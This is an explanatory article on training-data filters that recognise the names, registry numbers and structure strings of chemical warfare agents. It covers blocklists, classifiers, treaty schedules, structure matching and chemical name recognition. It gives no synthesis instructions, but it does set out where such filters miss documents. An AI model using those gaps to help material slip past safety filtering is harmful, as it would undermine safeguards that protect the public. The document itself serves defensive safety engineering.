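# Matching the names and identifiers of chemical warfare agents in training-data filters

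## What does a training-data filter for chemical weapons have to recognise?

Training-data filtering removes documents from a collection of text before a language model learns from it. Developers use it to remove duplicates, personal data and, more recently, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. For chemical weapons, a filter can search for a list of the chemicals' names, their military codes, and the numbers and strings chemists use to index them. This takes little computation, even for a huge collection. How well it works depends on how many of the ways people write each chemical are on the list, and on how often a page that mentions one contains anything dangerous.

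### Why remove text before training

A language model acquires its general knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. The models trained in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) were small by current standards, yet their pretraining set held about 500 billion tokens from some 410 million English web documents. A collection that size is too large for people to read, so web text about chemical weapons gets in along with everything else.

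Most safeguards are added after a model is trained. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to make it forget what it has learned, which researchers call unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo unlearning. Filtering the data beforehand holds up better. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on subjects close to biological weapons from their data, then attacked the resulting models with 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of similar material. The filtered models still knew less about the subject than an unfiltered one. The accompanying blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model that never learned the dangerous facts is of little help even to a user who has completely defeated its refusals.

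O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can still use a dangerous passage that someone pastes into its prompt or that a search tool fetches for it. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that alignment research also serves as a toolkit for censors, makes the same point and adds that only well-resourced actors can afford to change the data and train again from scratch. Mistakes in a filter are therefore expensive to correct, and a model will normally keep what it learned from a document the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, for models far from the frontier.

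Developers' filtering practices vary a good deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection "for individual harms" to future work. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. In one published account from a large developer, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

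### The pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence marks a document for removal or review. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms go into the training set with no further check. About 92% of the pretraining documents entered the training set this way. The rest can go to a classifier, a small trained model that scores passages for unwanted content. Many documents are too long for the classifier to process at once, so it scores them in chunks, and the filter drops the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

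The string lookups come first because they run on ordinary processors and split easily across many machines. The classifier then reads only the small share of documents that the lookups pick out. Even with the classifier included, filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did. The classifier that did best in tests by Chen and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, and was too expensive to run over a whole corpus. Matching the names of harmful entities was the cheapest method they tried.

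In a cascade like this, the classifier receives only the documents that the blocklist flags, so it can clear harmless documents flagged by mistake but cannot catch dangerous ones that the blocklist missed. If the blocklist flags 80% of the dangerous documents and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the pipeline removes 72% of the dangerous documents, and a better classifier could raise that to at most 80%.

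Developers can combine the blocklist and the classifier in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on data from which they had deleted every document with two or more blocklist hits, without using the classifier. This is cruder, but safer if the main concern is missing harmful documents. Chen and colleagues tried running a name list alongside a classifier that scored every document, so that either could flag a document by itself. A gap in the list then does less harm, because the classifier still scores the document. They also scored each document by the density of harmful names in it, which is a little more informative than checking whether a name occurs at all.

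### The treaty and its schedules

For chemical weapons the obvious source of terms is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty banning them, in force since 1997. It had 193 member states in November 2026, by the count in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, oversees it. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sorts toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them into three schedules:

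- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that could readily serve as such, and that have little or no peaceful use. Sarin, VX and sulfur mustard are here.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose a risk, some of them former weapons, but that industry may well make in large quantities for ordinary purposes.

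A chemical on any of these lists is a scheduled chemical. The grouping suggests a difficulty for name matching. The name of a Schedule 3 substance probably appears far more often in trade statistics and factory safety sheets than in texts about weapons, whereas there are few innocent industrial reasons for the name of a Schedule 1 agent to appear.

The schedules tell states and inspectors which chemicals fall under the treaty's verification rules, and the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Some entries cover a whole family of related structures, so a list of every name in the annex would still miss some scheduled chemicals. The companion reference that India's treaty authority describes in NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* is revised regularly as states declare more scheduled chemicals and registry numbers change. National governments and export-control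 groups such as the Australia Group also keep their own lists. The website Costanzi Research collects these lists, annotates them with structures, and points to a free American University tool that screens names and other text identifiers against them. Filtering training data is a similar task, but at a vastly larger scale and with much messier text.

### One substance, many strings

Here, an identifier is any string that refers to a specific chemical. Caffeine is a harmless example that shows the range of identifiers as well as any scheduled chemical would.

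| Kind of identifier | Caffeine | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday name | caffeine | The ordinary word |
| Systematic name | 1,3,7-trimethyl-3,7-dihydro-1H-purine-2,6-dione | Spells out the structure by the rules of IUPAC, the international chemistry union |
| CAS number | 58-08-2 | A registry number from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which says nothing about structure |
| SMILES | `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C` | A line of text that spells out the molecule atom by atom; one molecule has many valid SMILES |
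| InChI | `InChI=1S/C8H10N4O2/…/h4H,1-3H3` | A standardised structure string, built in layers; the dots stand for the long middle layer, which lists how the atoms connect |
| InChIKey | `RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N` | A 27-character hash of the InChI |
| Trade name | No-Doz, Vivarin | A seller's brand |
| Foreign-language name | Koffein (German), Kofein (Czech), Caffeina (Italian) | The everyday word elsewhere |
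| Code | NSC 5036 | A short label from an institution's own scheme |

Caffeine has no military code, so the last row gives a laboratory collection number instead. Chemical warfare agents do have military codes, and these are only two letters long: GB for sarin, HD for sulfur mustard, and VX, which is also the agent's common name.

NORMAN Suspect List Exchange's *Caffeine* entry, a page in a university-hosted chemical database, gives both the registry number and the structure strings. A filter that matched everything on that page would still be far from complete. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) lists well over a hundred names for caffeine. Several are systematic names that differ only in word order or atom numbering, and three have the format of a CAS number. The list also includes supplier catalogue codes, the misspelling "Caffine", and brand names such as "Stim" that could match text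 unrelated to caffeine. Copying the whole list into a blocklist would therefore catch more documents that mention caffeine and more that don't, while leaving entries out would catch fewer of both.

### Counting what a filter finds

Recall and precision describe that trade-off. Recall is the share of target material that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged material that is target material.

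Suppose a developer wanted a model that could not explain how to decaffeinate coffee, and searched 1,000 documents for "caffeine" and a few synonyms. Twenty of the documents explain decaffeination. The search flags 50 documents, and 16 of those are among the twenty. Recall is 16/20, or 80%. Precision is 16/50, or 32%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.32 × 0.80 / 1.12 ≈ 0.46

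F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two figures. A filter that flagged all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall and 2% precision, so their plain average would be 0.51, but its F1 would be 0.04. Accuracy, the share of documents that the filter sorts correctly, is misleading here because the search above gets 962 of the 1,000 right, while a filter that flagged nothing would get 980.

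Chen and colleagues used F1 to compare their classifiers, which is reasonable for choosing between methods. But F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and few developers building a safety filter would agree. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered to keep misses down. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which targets writing about hostile AI rather than chemistry, was also explicitly designed to limit misses. Its goal was to catch all 230 unwanted documents in a hand-labelled set while removing less than a tenth of the training data.

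Precision also depends on how rare the target is. The caffeine search wrongly flagged 34 of 980 irrelevant documents, about 3.5%. With the same error rates on a test set in which half the documents explain decaffeination, precision would rise to about 96% while recall stayed at 80%. Documents about chemical weapons are presumably a tiny minority of the web, so a filter's precision on a balanced test set gives little idea of how much harmless text it would delete there.

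Recall can be measured per mention or per document, and the two figures can differ widely. Mention recall is the share of identifier occurrences that the matcher recognises, and document recall is the share of relevant documents that the filter finds. For example, a matcher might recognise 60% of all occurrences in 100 documents that each name a substance five times. If its misses are random, the chance that it misses all five in a given document is 0.4⁵, about 1%, so a filter that acts on a single hit finds about 99% of the documents. A filter that requires two hits finds about 91%. But misses are probably not random, because an author who uses an unlisted spelling tends to use it throughout, and a bad scan damages a whole document. In the extreme case, the matcher recognises every mention in 60 documents and none in the other 40, so document recall is 60% under either rule. A developer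 cannot tell from mention recall alone which of these situations applies.

Document recall is the measure that matters for a filter that removes whole documents, but a filter can also remove shorter passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn a capability from short passages inside longer documents, and argues that deleting the whole document to remove such a passage discards much harmless text. A filter that removes only passages has to locate each one, so identifying the right documents is not enough.

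### Naming and teaching

The decaffeination example relied on an unstated assumption about what the filter *should* find. Suppose 52 of the 1,000 documents name caffeine in some form, and the search caught 50 of them, missing two that used only the German word. The search then has 96% recall and 100% precision at detecting documents that name caffeine. The same 50 flags give it 80% recall and 32% precision at detecting documents that explain decaffeination. Two of the four explanations it missed were the German documents. The other two described the process without naming caffeine, so no synonym list would have found them.

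A newspaper report of a sarin attack and a technical manual may contain all the same names, so a filter that only matches names cannot tell them apart. The OPCW's annex is dense with the identifiers of scheduled chemicals, so a filter that scores documents by the density of identifiers would probably rank it high, though the annex gives no instructions for making anything. Human-written rules tend to judge text by its content. For example, a chemical moderation rule printed in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) flags conversation about a Schedule 1 chemical only when it turns to listed activities such as acquisition or production. A blocklist cannot apply a rule like that, which is one reason to follow it with a classifier.

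A document's format is also a poor guide to whether a filter should remove it. O'Brien and colleagues took nearly all their expert-labelled examples from scientific papers, and warned that the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. It is also not always clear what counts as teaching, because general scientific knowledge has both legitimate and malicious uses. Chen and colleagues leave open how far filtering can separate the two.

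## Why is a list of names and CAS numbers not enough?

A blocklist made by copying every name and CAS number from the treaty's Annex on Chemicals would contain fewer than two in every thousand of the scheduled chemicals that had CAS numbers by 2016. An OPCW briefing from that year puts the number of such chemicals at about 30,000. It counts only 55 CAS numbers in the annex, and three of those belong to chemicals outside the schedules, such as a commercial pesticide that the annex mentions only to exempt it.

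Most of this gap comes from entries that describe whole families of chemicals without listing the members. The Chemical Abstracts Service also widens it by giving several numbers to what most people would call one substance.

### Single entries and family entries

All 17 entries in Schedule 3 name single chemicals. The Schedule 1 entry for sulfur mustard lists all nine of its members with their CAS numbers, so a blocklist can reproduce it in full. The entry that includes sarin instead describes a fixed core of atoms with two positions where the attached group can vary, and gives sarin and one other agent as examples.

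OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats, explains how to read such an entry. The variable parts are alkyl groups, which are branches made only of carbon and hydrogen atoms joined by single bonds. In sarin's entry, one position can hold any alkyl group with up to ten carbon atoms, in a chain or a ring. The other can hold methyl, ethyl or either of the two forms of propyl.

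Esters, the compounds behind many fruit smells, show how many chemicals a rule like this can cover. Suppose one line of a control list covered every simple ester with an alkyl group of up to ten carbons on one side and one of those four small groups on the other. Leaving out rings and mirror-image forms, there is one alkyl group with one carbon atom, one with two, two with three, four with four, eight with five, and 507 with ten. The total for one to ten carbons is 879, and combining each with the four small groups gives 3,516 esters. Ethyl butanoate, which smells of pineapple, is among them, but most of the others probably don't appear in any document.

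Allowing rings makes the number much larger. *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) puts the first entry of Schedule 1 at over two million chemicals. The OPCW's 2016 briefing gave a lower figure, over 1.3 million for the first three entries together. The two counts may differ over which rings are too strained to include and whether mirror-image forms count separately. Both topics are discussed in *Nomenclature, Chemical Abstracts Service Numbers, Isomer Enumeration, Ring Strain and Stereochemistry*, a paper by OPCW staff and others that Costanzi and colleagues cite for their figure. On either count, the great majority of members have never had a name or CAS number in print. One Schedule 2 entry requires such a small structural feature that the briefing describes its membership as "limited only by imagination". Some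 of its members are flame retardants, so a filter that recognised the whole family would also flag much ordinary industrial chemistry.

The drafters used families so that the treaty would cover close relatives of known agents, including ones that nobody had yet made. By contrast, the Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls, names each chemical individually in its list of weapons ingredients and gives its CAS number. The list had 89 entries when Costanzi and colleagues wrote, and the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) has 91.

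Listing families of chemicals and listing individual chemicals suit different readers. OPCW inspectors are chemists and can work out whether a structure belongs to a family. Customs officers mostly can't, and they have little time, so they need a name or number to compare with the paperwork. But when chemicals are listed individually, a close relative of a listed chemical stays uncontrolled until someone adds it. Costanzi and colleagues want the Australia Group to adopt families for some entries, but they warn against defining families so broadly that they include chemicals of little security concern.

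Both kinds of list can lag behind events. The schedules did not cover the nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England. In December 2019, the treaty's members added four entries to Schedule 1, two of them large families that cover agents of that type. A blocklist copied from the annex in 2018 would have had no term for the Salisbury agent, despite daily newspaper coverage.

A blocklist made of strings lists individual chemicals, as the Australia Group's list does, whatever source the developer starts from. The closest it can come to covering a family is to list all the known members. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) lists up to 35,849 chemicals, including every scheduled chemical that had received a CAS number by 2021. NACWC gives 35,942 for a later version, including 2,236 that member states had declared by the end of 2023. The OPCW says that families make an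 exhaustive database impossible.

For the chemicals it contains, the database would supply most of the missing CAS numbers. Names are harder, because the OPCW provides systematic names, trade names and synonyms only "when available". CAS numbers are also the intellectual property of the American Chemical Society, and nobody may redistribute them without written permission. A developer who wanted to publish its blocklist for others to check would have to deal with this restriction first.

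### One substance, several CAS numbers

A single list entry can correspond to several CAS numbers. *What Is The Language of Chemistry?*, an OPCW explainer by Pontes, shows this with sarin and its variants. Caffeine and carvone, a flavouring found in spearmint and caraway, illustrate most of the same cases.

| What differs | Usual entry | Variant with its own number |
|---|---|---|
| Water held in the crystal (a hydrate) | Caffeine, 58-08-2 | Caffeine monohydrate, 5743-12-4 |
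| Heavier atoms of the same element (an isotopic label) | Caffeine, 58-08-2 | Caffeine with three carbon-13 atoms, 78072-66-9 |
| A second ingredient (a mixture) | Caffeine, 58-08-2 | Caffeine citrate, 69-22-7 |
| Arrangement in space (a stereoisomer) | Carvone, form unspecified, 99-49-0 | Spearmint form, 6485-40-1; caraway form, 2244-16-8 |

Pontes adds inclusion complexes, in which a larger molecule encloses the chemical. The Chemical Abstracts Service assigns separate numbers in each case because its users need them. A chemist ordering labelled caffeine for a laboratory test, for example, needs to be sure of not getting the ordinary kind. Ordinary caffeine already contains some of the heavier carbon-13 atoms. Its usual number covers this natural mix, while a sample deliberately enriched in carbon-13 gets its own number.

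Some chemicals also have no CAS number. The Chemical Abstracts Service assigns one only after a chemical appears in the scientific or patent literature (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018, *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*). If a laboratory makes an isotopically labelled version of a scheduled chemical and never publishes, a filter has no number to match.

These differences caused trouble for the treaty. Some people had argued that one labelled version of sarin belonged in Schedule 2, and that another was not a scheduled chemical at all, because the entry's wording specified ordinary methyl groups. The head of the OPCW asked its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to settle the question. In April 2016 the board recommended that "the molecular parent structure of a chemical" should decide whether an entry covers it. Under this rule, labelled forms and stereoisomers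 belong to the same schedule as the parent, whatever their CAS number and even if they have none. The board reasoned that these variants keep the chemical features that make the parent toxic or useful for producing something toxic.

The board had already warned in 2008 that CAS numbers and structures do not match one to one. It advised against giving the numbers any regulatory force, though it still considered them useful for identification. The Australia Group takes much the same position. A technical note to its list extends control to hydrates, labelled forms and stereoisomers of a listed chemical regardless of name or number, so even a list of single chemicals covers forms whose names and numbers do not appear on it.

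Past weapons programmes filled munitions with a blend of sulfur mustard and a related agent. Both ingredients are in Schedule 1 with their own CAS numbers, but the blend has a third number that does not appear in the schedules. The salts of a chemical also have their own CAS numbers, and the treaty includes salts in some entries but not in others.

The United Kingdom changed its rules in response to the board's advice. Since April 2017 it has used chemical structure to decide which Schedule 1 chemicals need a licence, and it counts labelled versions, stereoisomers and the corresponding salts. The broader rule came with exemptions for certain shellfish poisoning test kits, which contain the Schedule 1 toxin saxitoxin, and for some cancer treatments with very small amounts of nitrogen mustard. A filter that listed every variant would face the same overlap with medical uses, because its list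 would also match text in medical papers and drug information.

I expect the missing variant numbers to matter less for a training-data filter than they did for regulators. Writers normally call a labelled form of caffeine something like "caffeine-d9" or "labelled caffeine", and a search for "caffeine" can find both. The same should hold for scheduled chemicals. Chemists use labelled agents mainly to develop detection methods and study how the agents act, and their papers are likely to name the parent compound somewhere. Missing numbers would matter more in documents that identify chemicals only by number, such as inventories and shipping records, but those rarely explain how to do anything.

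### Comparing structures instead of strings

Costanzi and colleagues built a tool that avoids the dependence on listed names and numbers. The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) is a prototype for customs officers who need to know whether a chemical on an export form is under control. It runs on Instant JChem, a commercial program for storing and searching chemical structures. Using the imaginary ester list from earlier, a query for isoamyl acetate, which smells of bananas, would go like this:

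1. The officer types in the name. A CAS number or a structure string would also work, and someone with training in chemistry could draw the molecule.
2. The program converts the input into a structure, meaning a record of the atoms and how they connect.
3. It standardises the structure so that variants of one chemical come out alike. Isoamyl acetate with a heavy-hydrogen label would end up with the same structure as the ordinary kind.
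4. It compares the result with the structures in the database. For a single entry, the two must be the same. For a family, the database holds a generic structure, a fixed core with rules about what can be attached to it. Isoamyl acetate has the ester core, a five-carbon group on one side and a methyl group on the other, so it fits.
5. The program shows how many entries matched on each control list, and the officer can open them.

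This works even if nobody has put isoamyl acetate on the list. The officer can also type a name that no control list contains, as long as the program can convert it. By 2023 the database covered eight control lists, including the CWC schedules, according to *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) from the Stimson Center, the Washington research institute that leads the project.

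The second step is the weak point, because Costanzi and colleagues report that Instant JChem cannot convert some names and some CAS numbers. For one labelled chemical, it failed on both the name and the number but handled the structure strings. This helps with databases, which often contain such strings, but less with ordinary prose, which seldom does. During tests in June, October and November 2022, users had to look chemicals up in outside databases such as PubChem before they could search successfully.

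The prototype also can't pick a chemical's name out of a longer entry that includes quantities, concentrations or packaging. An officer has to find the relevant words and type them in, one query at a time. These limits emerged in testing. The Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) says that the team used randomly selected, anonymised customs declarations and then drew up requirements for a web-based version. Neither Stimson account gives the share of chemicals the tool identified correctly, so its recall is unknown even for its intended task.

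### From one customs query to billions of documents

A customs officer starts with a form that is known to describe a chemical, but a training-data filter has to search text on every subject, most of which mentions no chemicals. The filter must find the strings that might be chemical names before it can convert them, and the prototype cannot do this. Other software can, but it makes errors, and any name it misses never reaches the structure comparison.

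Speed is probably a lesser problem. Costanzi and colleagues say a search takes a few seconds, but that is for a person using a desktop program. At two seconds per query, searching for one candidate name from each of the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining set would take 26 years on one machine, or nine and a half days on a thousand. A filter could run fewer queries by storing the result for each distinct string, so that the program converted "caffeine" only once, and by skipping the many documents with no candidate names.

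To save compute, a developer could run the structure comparison once, in advance, over a large catalogue of known chemicals and add the names and numbers of those that fall within a scheduled family to the blocklist. The filter would then need only fast string lookups. The OPCW's database already provides much of this, since it lists the known members of the families. The Stimson Center is considering adding that database to its planned tool, while keeping generic structures so that the tool can also recognise members that chemists make later.

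The same chemical can have many valid systematic names, and a precomputed list catches only the ones it contains, whereas conversion can recognise a name that no one has recorded. Searching for pieces of names would recover some of the missed names. In the ester example, nearly every systematic name in the family ends in "acetate", "propanoate", "butanoate" or "2-methylpropanoate", so a search for those endings would find thousands of esters that no list contains. It would also flag harmless pages that mention ethyl acetate, which is often in nail polish remover. That might be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, but it would be a poor rule for deleting documents.

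I think full structure matching is worthwhile only for text that is already likely to be about chemistry, such as patents, journal articles and database exports. These sources often use systematic names and structure strings, and there are far fewer of them than general web pages. No published test of the NCCT covers this kind of text, so a developer would have to measure the gain on its own data.

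### Family members that nobody has written about

The figure of two million chemicals counts the possible substances the treaty covers, so it overstates how many a blocklist would need to include. An inspector may have to identify a chemical in a drum even if no one has ever published on it, but a filter only handles text. If no document mentions a particular member of a family, the filter has nothing to remove, and the model can't learn about that member from the training data.

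The number that matters for a filter is therefore closer to the 36,000 or so chemicals in the OPCW's database than to two million. Even that probably overstates the problem, because most writing about chemical weapons is likely to be about a few well-known agents. Many of the other chemicals may appear only in a few specialist papers. If such a paper deals with weapons, it will often mention a familiar agent for comparison, and the filter can find it by that name.

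A filter that uses only a list of names and CAS numbers would miss some documents. New chemicals appear in print after a list is compiled, and the 2022 version of the OPCW's database includes CAS numbers only up to 2021. A theoretical study might model a structure that nobody has made, and that structure would have no CAS number under the rule that Timperley and colleagues describe. Papers on pesticides or flame retardants may discuss a member of a scheduled family without mentioning weapons or naming an agent. Much of that last group is ordinary chemistry that a developer might want to keep. How many documents of each kind a typical web collection contains is an open question that would take a labelled sample to answer.

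Leaving a chemical's name out of the training data also does not stop a model from reasoning about it. A model that has learned general chemistry may infer something about an unfamiliar member of a family from its better-known relatives, or from a description that a user supplies. Family matching might be more useful later, when a safeguard checks users' prompts and the model's answers. A user can type in a structure that no earlier document contains, and a generic structure could match it where a list of known names would not.

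## How are chemical names found in running text?

Finding chemical names in running text, which the NCCT leaves to an officer, is called named entity recognition. It is difficult because chemical names can contain spaces, commas, hyphens, brackets, apostrophes, digits and Greek letters, so a space or comma doesn't reliably mark where a name ends. Software can look names up in a dictionary, apply a grammar built from the rules for naming chemicals, or use a tagger trained on text in which people marked the names. Many systems combine these methods.

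### Looking names up

A blocklist is a small dictionary. If a program compared every word with every entry in turn, a longer list would mean a slower search. Programmers avoid this by storing the list as a tree of characters, called a trie. Each path spells one name, and a dot marks the end of a complete name:

```
start ─┬─ m ─ e ─ t ─ h ─ a ─ n ─ e ●
       ├─ e ─ t ─ h ─ a ─ n ─ e ●
       └─ p ─ r ─ o ─ p ─ a ─ n ─ e ●
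```

To look up "ethane", the program takes the branch that starts with e, follows it letter by letter, and reaches a dot after six letters. With "ethics" it stops at the fourth letter, because no branch continues with i. The number of steps depends mainly on the length of the word, so searching ten million names takes about as long as searching ten. Names that begin alike share a path, so adding "methanol" would take only two new letters.

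Sayle, Xie and colleagues, in *Improved chemical text mining of patents using infinite dictionaries*, a 2011 talk, also merged the endings that names have in common. This cuts the tree above from 20 letters to 12:

```
start ─┬─ m ─ e ─┐
       ├─ e ─────┴─ t ─ h ─┐
       └─ p ─ r ─ o ─ p ───┴─ a ─ n ─ e ●
```

The same structure shows whether a string could be the start of a longer name. After "acetic", for instance, the path continues through a space to "acid", so the program keeps reading.

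A dictionary can find only the strings it contains. Sayle and colleagues found 93 different names in patents for ethanolamine (SMILES `NCCO`), including 2-aminoethanol, 2-hydroxyethylamine, (2-hydroxyethyl)amine and at least one misspelling.

Ethanolamine has unusually many names. Sayle and colleagues extracted 5.0 million distinct names from 8.3 million patents, and their software converted 4.2 million of those into 3.3 million distinct structures, an average of about 1.3 names per structure. Widely used chemicals probably have more names because more people write about them, and the same may be true of the best-known warfare agents.

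Sayle and colleagues concluded that dictionaries have limited use for patents, where the most important names are often new, but are useful for abbreviations, registry numbers and trade names. Some of the team worked for NextMove, which sells grammar-based software, so they had an interest in finding that dictionaries were limited.

### Cleaning up a large list

PubChem, a public chemical database run by the US government, contains about 100 million synonyms. In *LeadMine*, a paper on NextMove's name-finding software, Lowe and Sayle (2015) reported cutting this list to 1.48 million terms. Most of the synonyms were database identifiers that were useless for text mining or easier to match with a grammar. Their filters also removed catalogue numbers, very short terms, terms containing words such as "gene" or "inhibitor", and terms that began with an ordinary English word not followed by "acid".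 Other rules added variants, so that "Bisphenol A" also matched "Bisphenol-A".

A large list of chemical names matches many ordinary words unless those matches are filtered out. Akhondi, Hettne and colleagues (2015), in *Recognition of chemical entities*, tested ten general chemical dictionaries on about 7,000 biomedical abstracts in which experts had marked the chemical names. A PubChem list of 19.4 million terms had the highest recall, 59.0%, but its precision was only 17.4%. The word "In", which is also the symbol for indium, produced 32,367 matches, only five of which referred to the metal. Discarding matches to a few hundred common or ambiguous words raised precision to 61.1% and lowered recall by 1.1 percentage points.

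This step is still needed even when people have carefully checked the names by hand. *Automatic vs. manual curation of a multi-source chemical dictionary* (Hettne, Williams and colleagues, 2010) compared two lists on a set of abstracts with about 1,200 marked names. The first contained the hand-checked names from ChemSpider, a public database, and covered about 84,000 chemicals. The second, Chemlist, was compiled by software from eight existing resources and covered about 279,000.

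| | Hand-checked (ChemSpider) | Automatic (Chemlist) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision before filtering | 43% | 20% |
| Precision after filtering | 87% | 67% |
| Recall after filtering | 19% | 40% |
| Recall, everyday names | 45% | 80% |
| Recall, multi-word systematic names | 8% | 21% |
| Recall, abbreviations | 1% | 22% |

The hand-checked list contained correct synonyms that made poor search terms, such as "As" for arsenic. Its recall was low mostly because the missed names were not on the list. Hettne and colleagues looked up samples of the missed names in the full online ChemSpider, which had over 23 million chemicals, and found 20 of 25 everyday names but only 3 of 25 systematic names.

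The kind of name a filter has to find therefore matters more than the size of the list. A patient developer can probably collect most everyday names for a few hundred chemicals, but systematic names are much harder to collect.

### Recognising names by their rules

A grammar stores the rules for building names, so it can accept a name that nobody has put on a list. This small one is adapted from Sayle and colleagues, with square brackets around the optional parts:

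```
stem        = meth | eth | prop | but
parent      = stem + ane
substituent = bromo | chloro | fluoro
name        = any number of ([digit-] substituent [-]) + parent
```

The grammar has only eight word pieces, but it accepts "propane", "chloroethane", "2-chloropropane" and "chlorofluoromethane". Because the substituent part can repeat, it accepts an unlimited number of names. Sayle and colleagues therefore called such grammars "infinite dictionaries". It also accepts "9-chloropropane", although propane has only three carbon atoms. This kind of error matters little in a filter, since few people write impossible names.

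To run a grammar quickly, software turns it into a finite-state machine, which works much like the character tree except that its paths can loop back. After "chloro", the machine can return to the point where another substituent may start, or go on to a stem such as "eth". The machine accepts the text if it ends in a state that marks a complete name.

LeadMine's grammar for systematic names has 486 rules. A single finite-state machine for all of them would be impractically large, so Lowe and Sayle built a main machine whose steps are smaller machines. The same small machine can then match "ethyl" in both "ethylbenzene" and "acetic acid ethyl ester", even though different text can follow it in each. Finite-state machines also cannot check that nested brackets close properly, so LeadMine keeps a separate record of brackets.

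By March 2011, an earlier NextMove grammar accepted 98.97% of the 234,142 names in one test collection and 91.23% of the 71,367 names in another. Both collections were clean lists of names, so the program did not have to find them in sentences.

A grammar does not help with "caffeine", which follows no naming rule. LeadMine therefore combines its rules with dictionaries, and it can recognise an everyday name with systematic pieces in front of it. Akhondi and colleagues combined LeadMine with two dictionaries and some patterns for laboratory codes to measure how the methods complement each other. Of the 37,469 names the combination found correctly, 9,480 were found only by LeadMine, and the largest group of these was systematic names. The names that only the dictionaries found were mostly formulas, abbreviations and everyday names.

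### Learning from labelled text

A tagger finds chemical names by giving each word one of three labels: B for the beginning of a name, I for a word inside one, and O for anything else.

| The | effect | of | isoamyl | acetate | was | small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | B | I | O | O |

People first label a collection of documents by hand, and the tagger learns to reproduce their labels. Older taggers mostly used conditional random fields, a statistical method that scores whole sequences of labels using features chosen by people, such as the characters in a word and the words around it. Neural taggers such as BioBERT first learn from large amounts of unlabelled biomedical text, which reduces the need for hand-chosen features. A large language model can label text from instructions in a prompt. In *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical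 named entity recognition* (2025), the model has to return a label for each word.

Because a tagger uses context, it can learn that "lead" is a metal in one sentence and a verb in another. It can also find names that were not in its training data, though less reliably. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2022) tested this on disease names. BioBERT found 93.3% of mentions whose wording had appeared in training, 74.9% of new synonyms for diseases it had been trained on, and 73.7% of mentions of new diseases.

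BioBERT did much worse on COVID-19, finding 45.7% of mentions after training on one set of labelled texts and 3.4% after training on another. It did much better when Kim and Kang replaced "COVID-19" with "COVID", which looks more like an ordinary disease name. Chemical names may differ, but a tagger could have similar trouble with an agent whose name has an unusual form.

### How much the methods find

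The standard comparison of systems for finding chemical names comes from CHEMDNER, a 2013 competition. Experts marked the chemical names in 10,000 abstracts from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. Competitors received 7,000 of these to develop their systems, and the organisers hid the other 3,000 among 17,000 decoys for the test. Twenty-seven teams submitted results, and 20 of them used machine learning.

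LeadMine, which uses hand-written rules, did about as well as the best learned tagger. An improved version later reached 89.9% precision and 85.4% recall. Lowe and Sayle had tuned it on the competition's 7,000 development abstracts, adding names it had missed. When Akhondi and colleagues ran LeadMine on the development abstracts with its default settings, it found only 47.4% of names. On an unfamiliar kind of text, such a tool is likely to perform closer to the untuned result.

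Language models have since raised the scores. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, reran the test on the 3,000 abstracts, which contain 25,351 marked names. In their system, ChemEAGLE, a specialist tagger called MolNER marks the names and a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, corrects them. The recall figures marked "at least" in the table are minimums calculated from F1.

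| System | Method | F1 | Mention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhondi and colleagues | Dictionaries, patterns and LeadMine with default settings | 77.8% | 71.2% |
| Best competition entry, 2013 | Conditional random field | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| LeadMine, 2014 | Grammar and dictionaries | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| BioBERT | Neural tagger | 80.7% | at least 68% |
| MolNER | Specialist tagger | 87.6% | at least 78% |
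| Four large language models, each alone | Prompting | 91.3–94.4% | at least 84–89% |
| ChemEAGLE | MolNER corrected by a language model | 95.7% | at least 92% |

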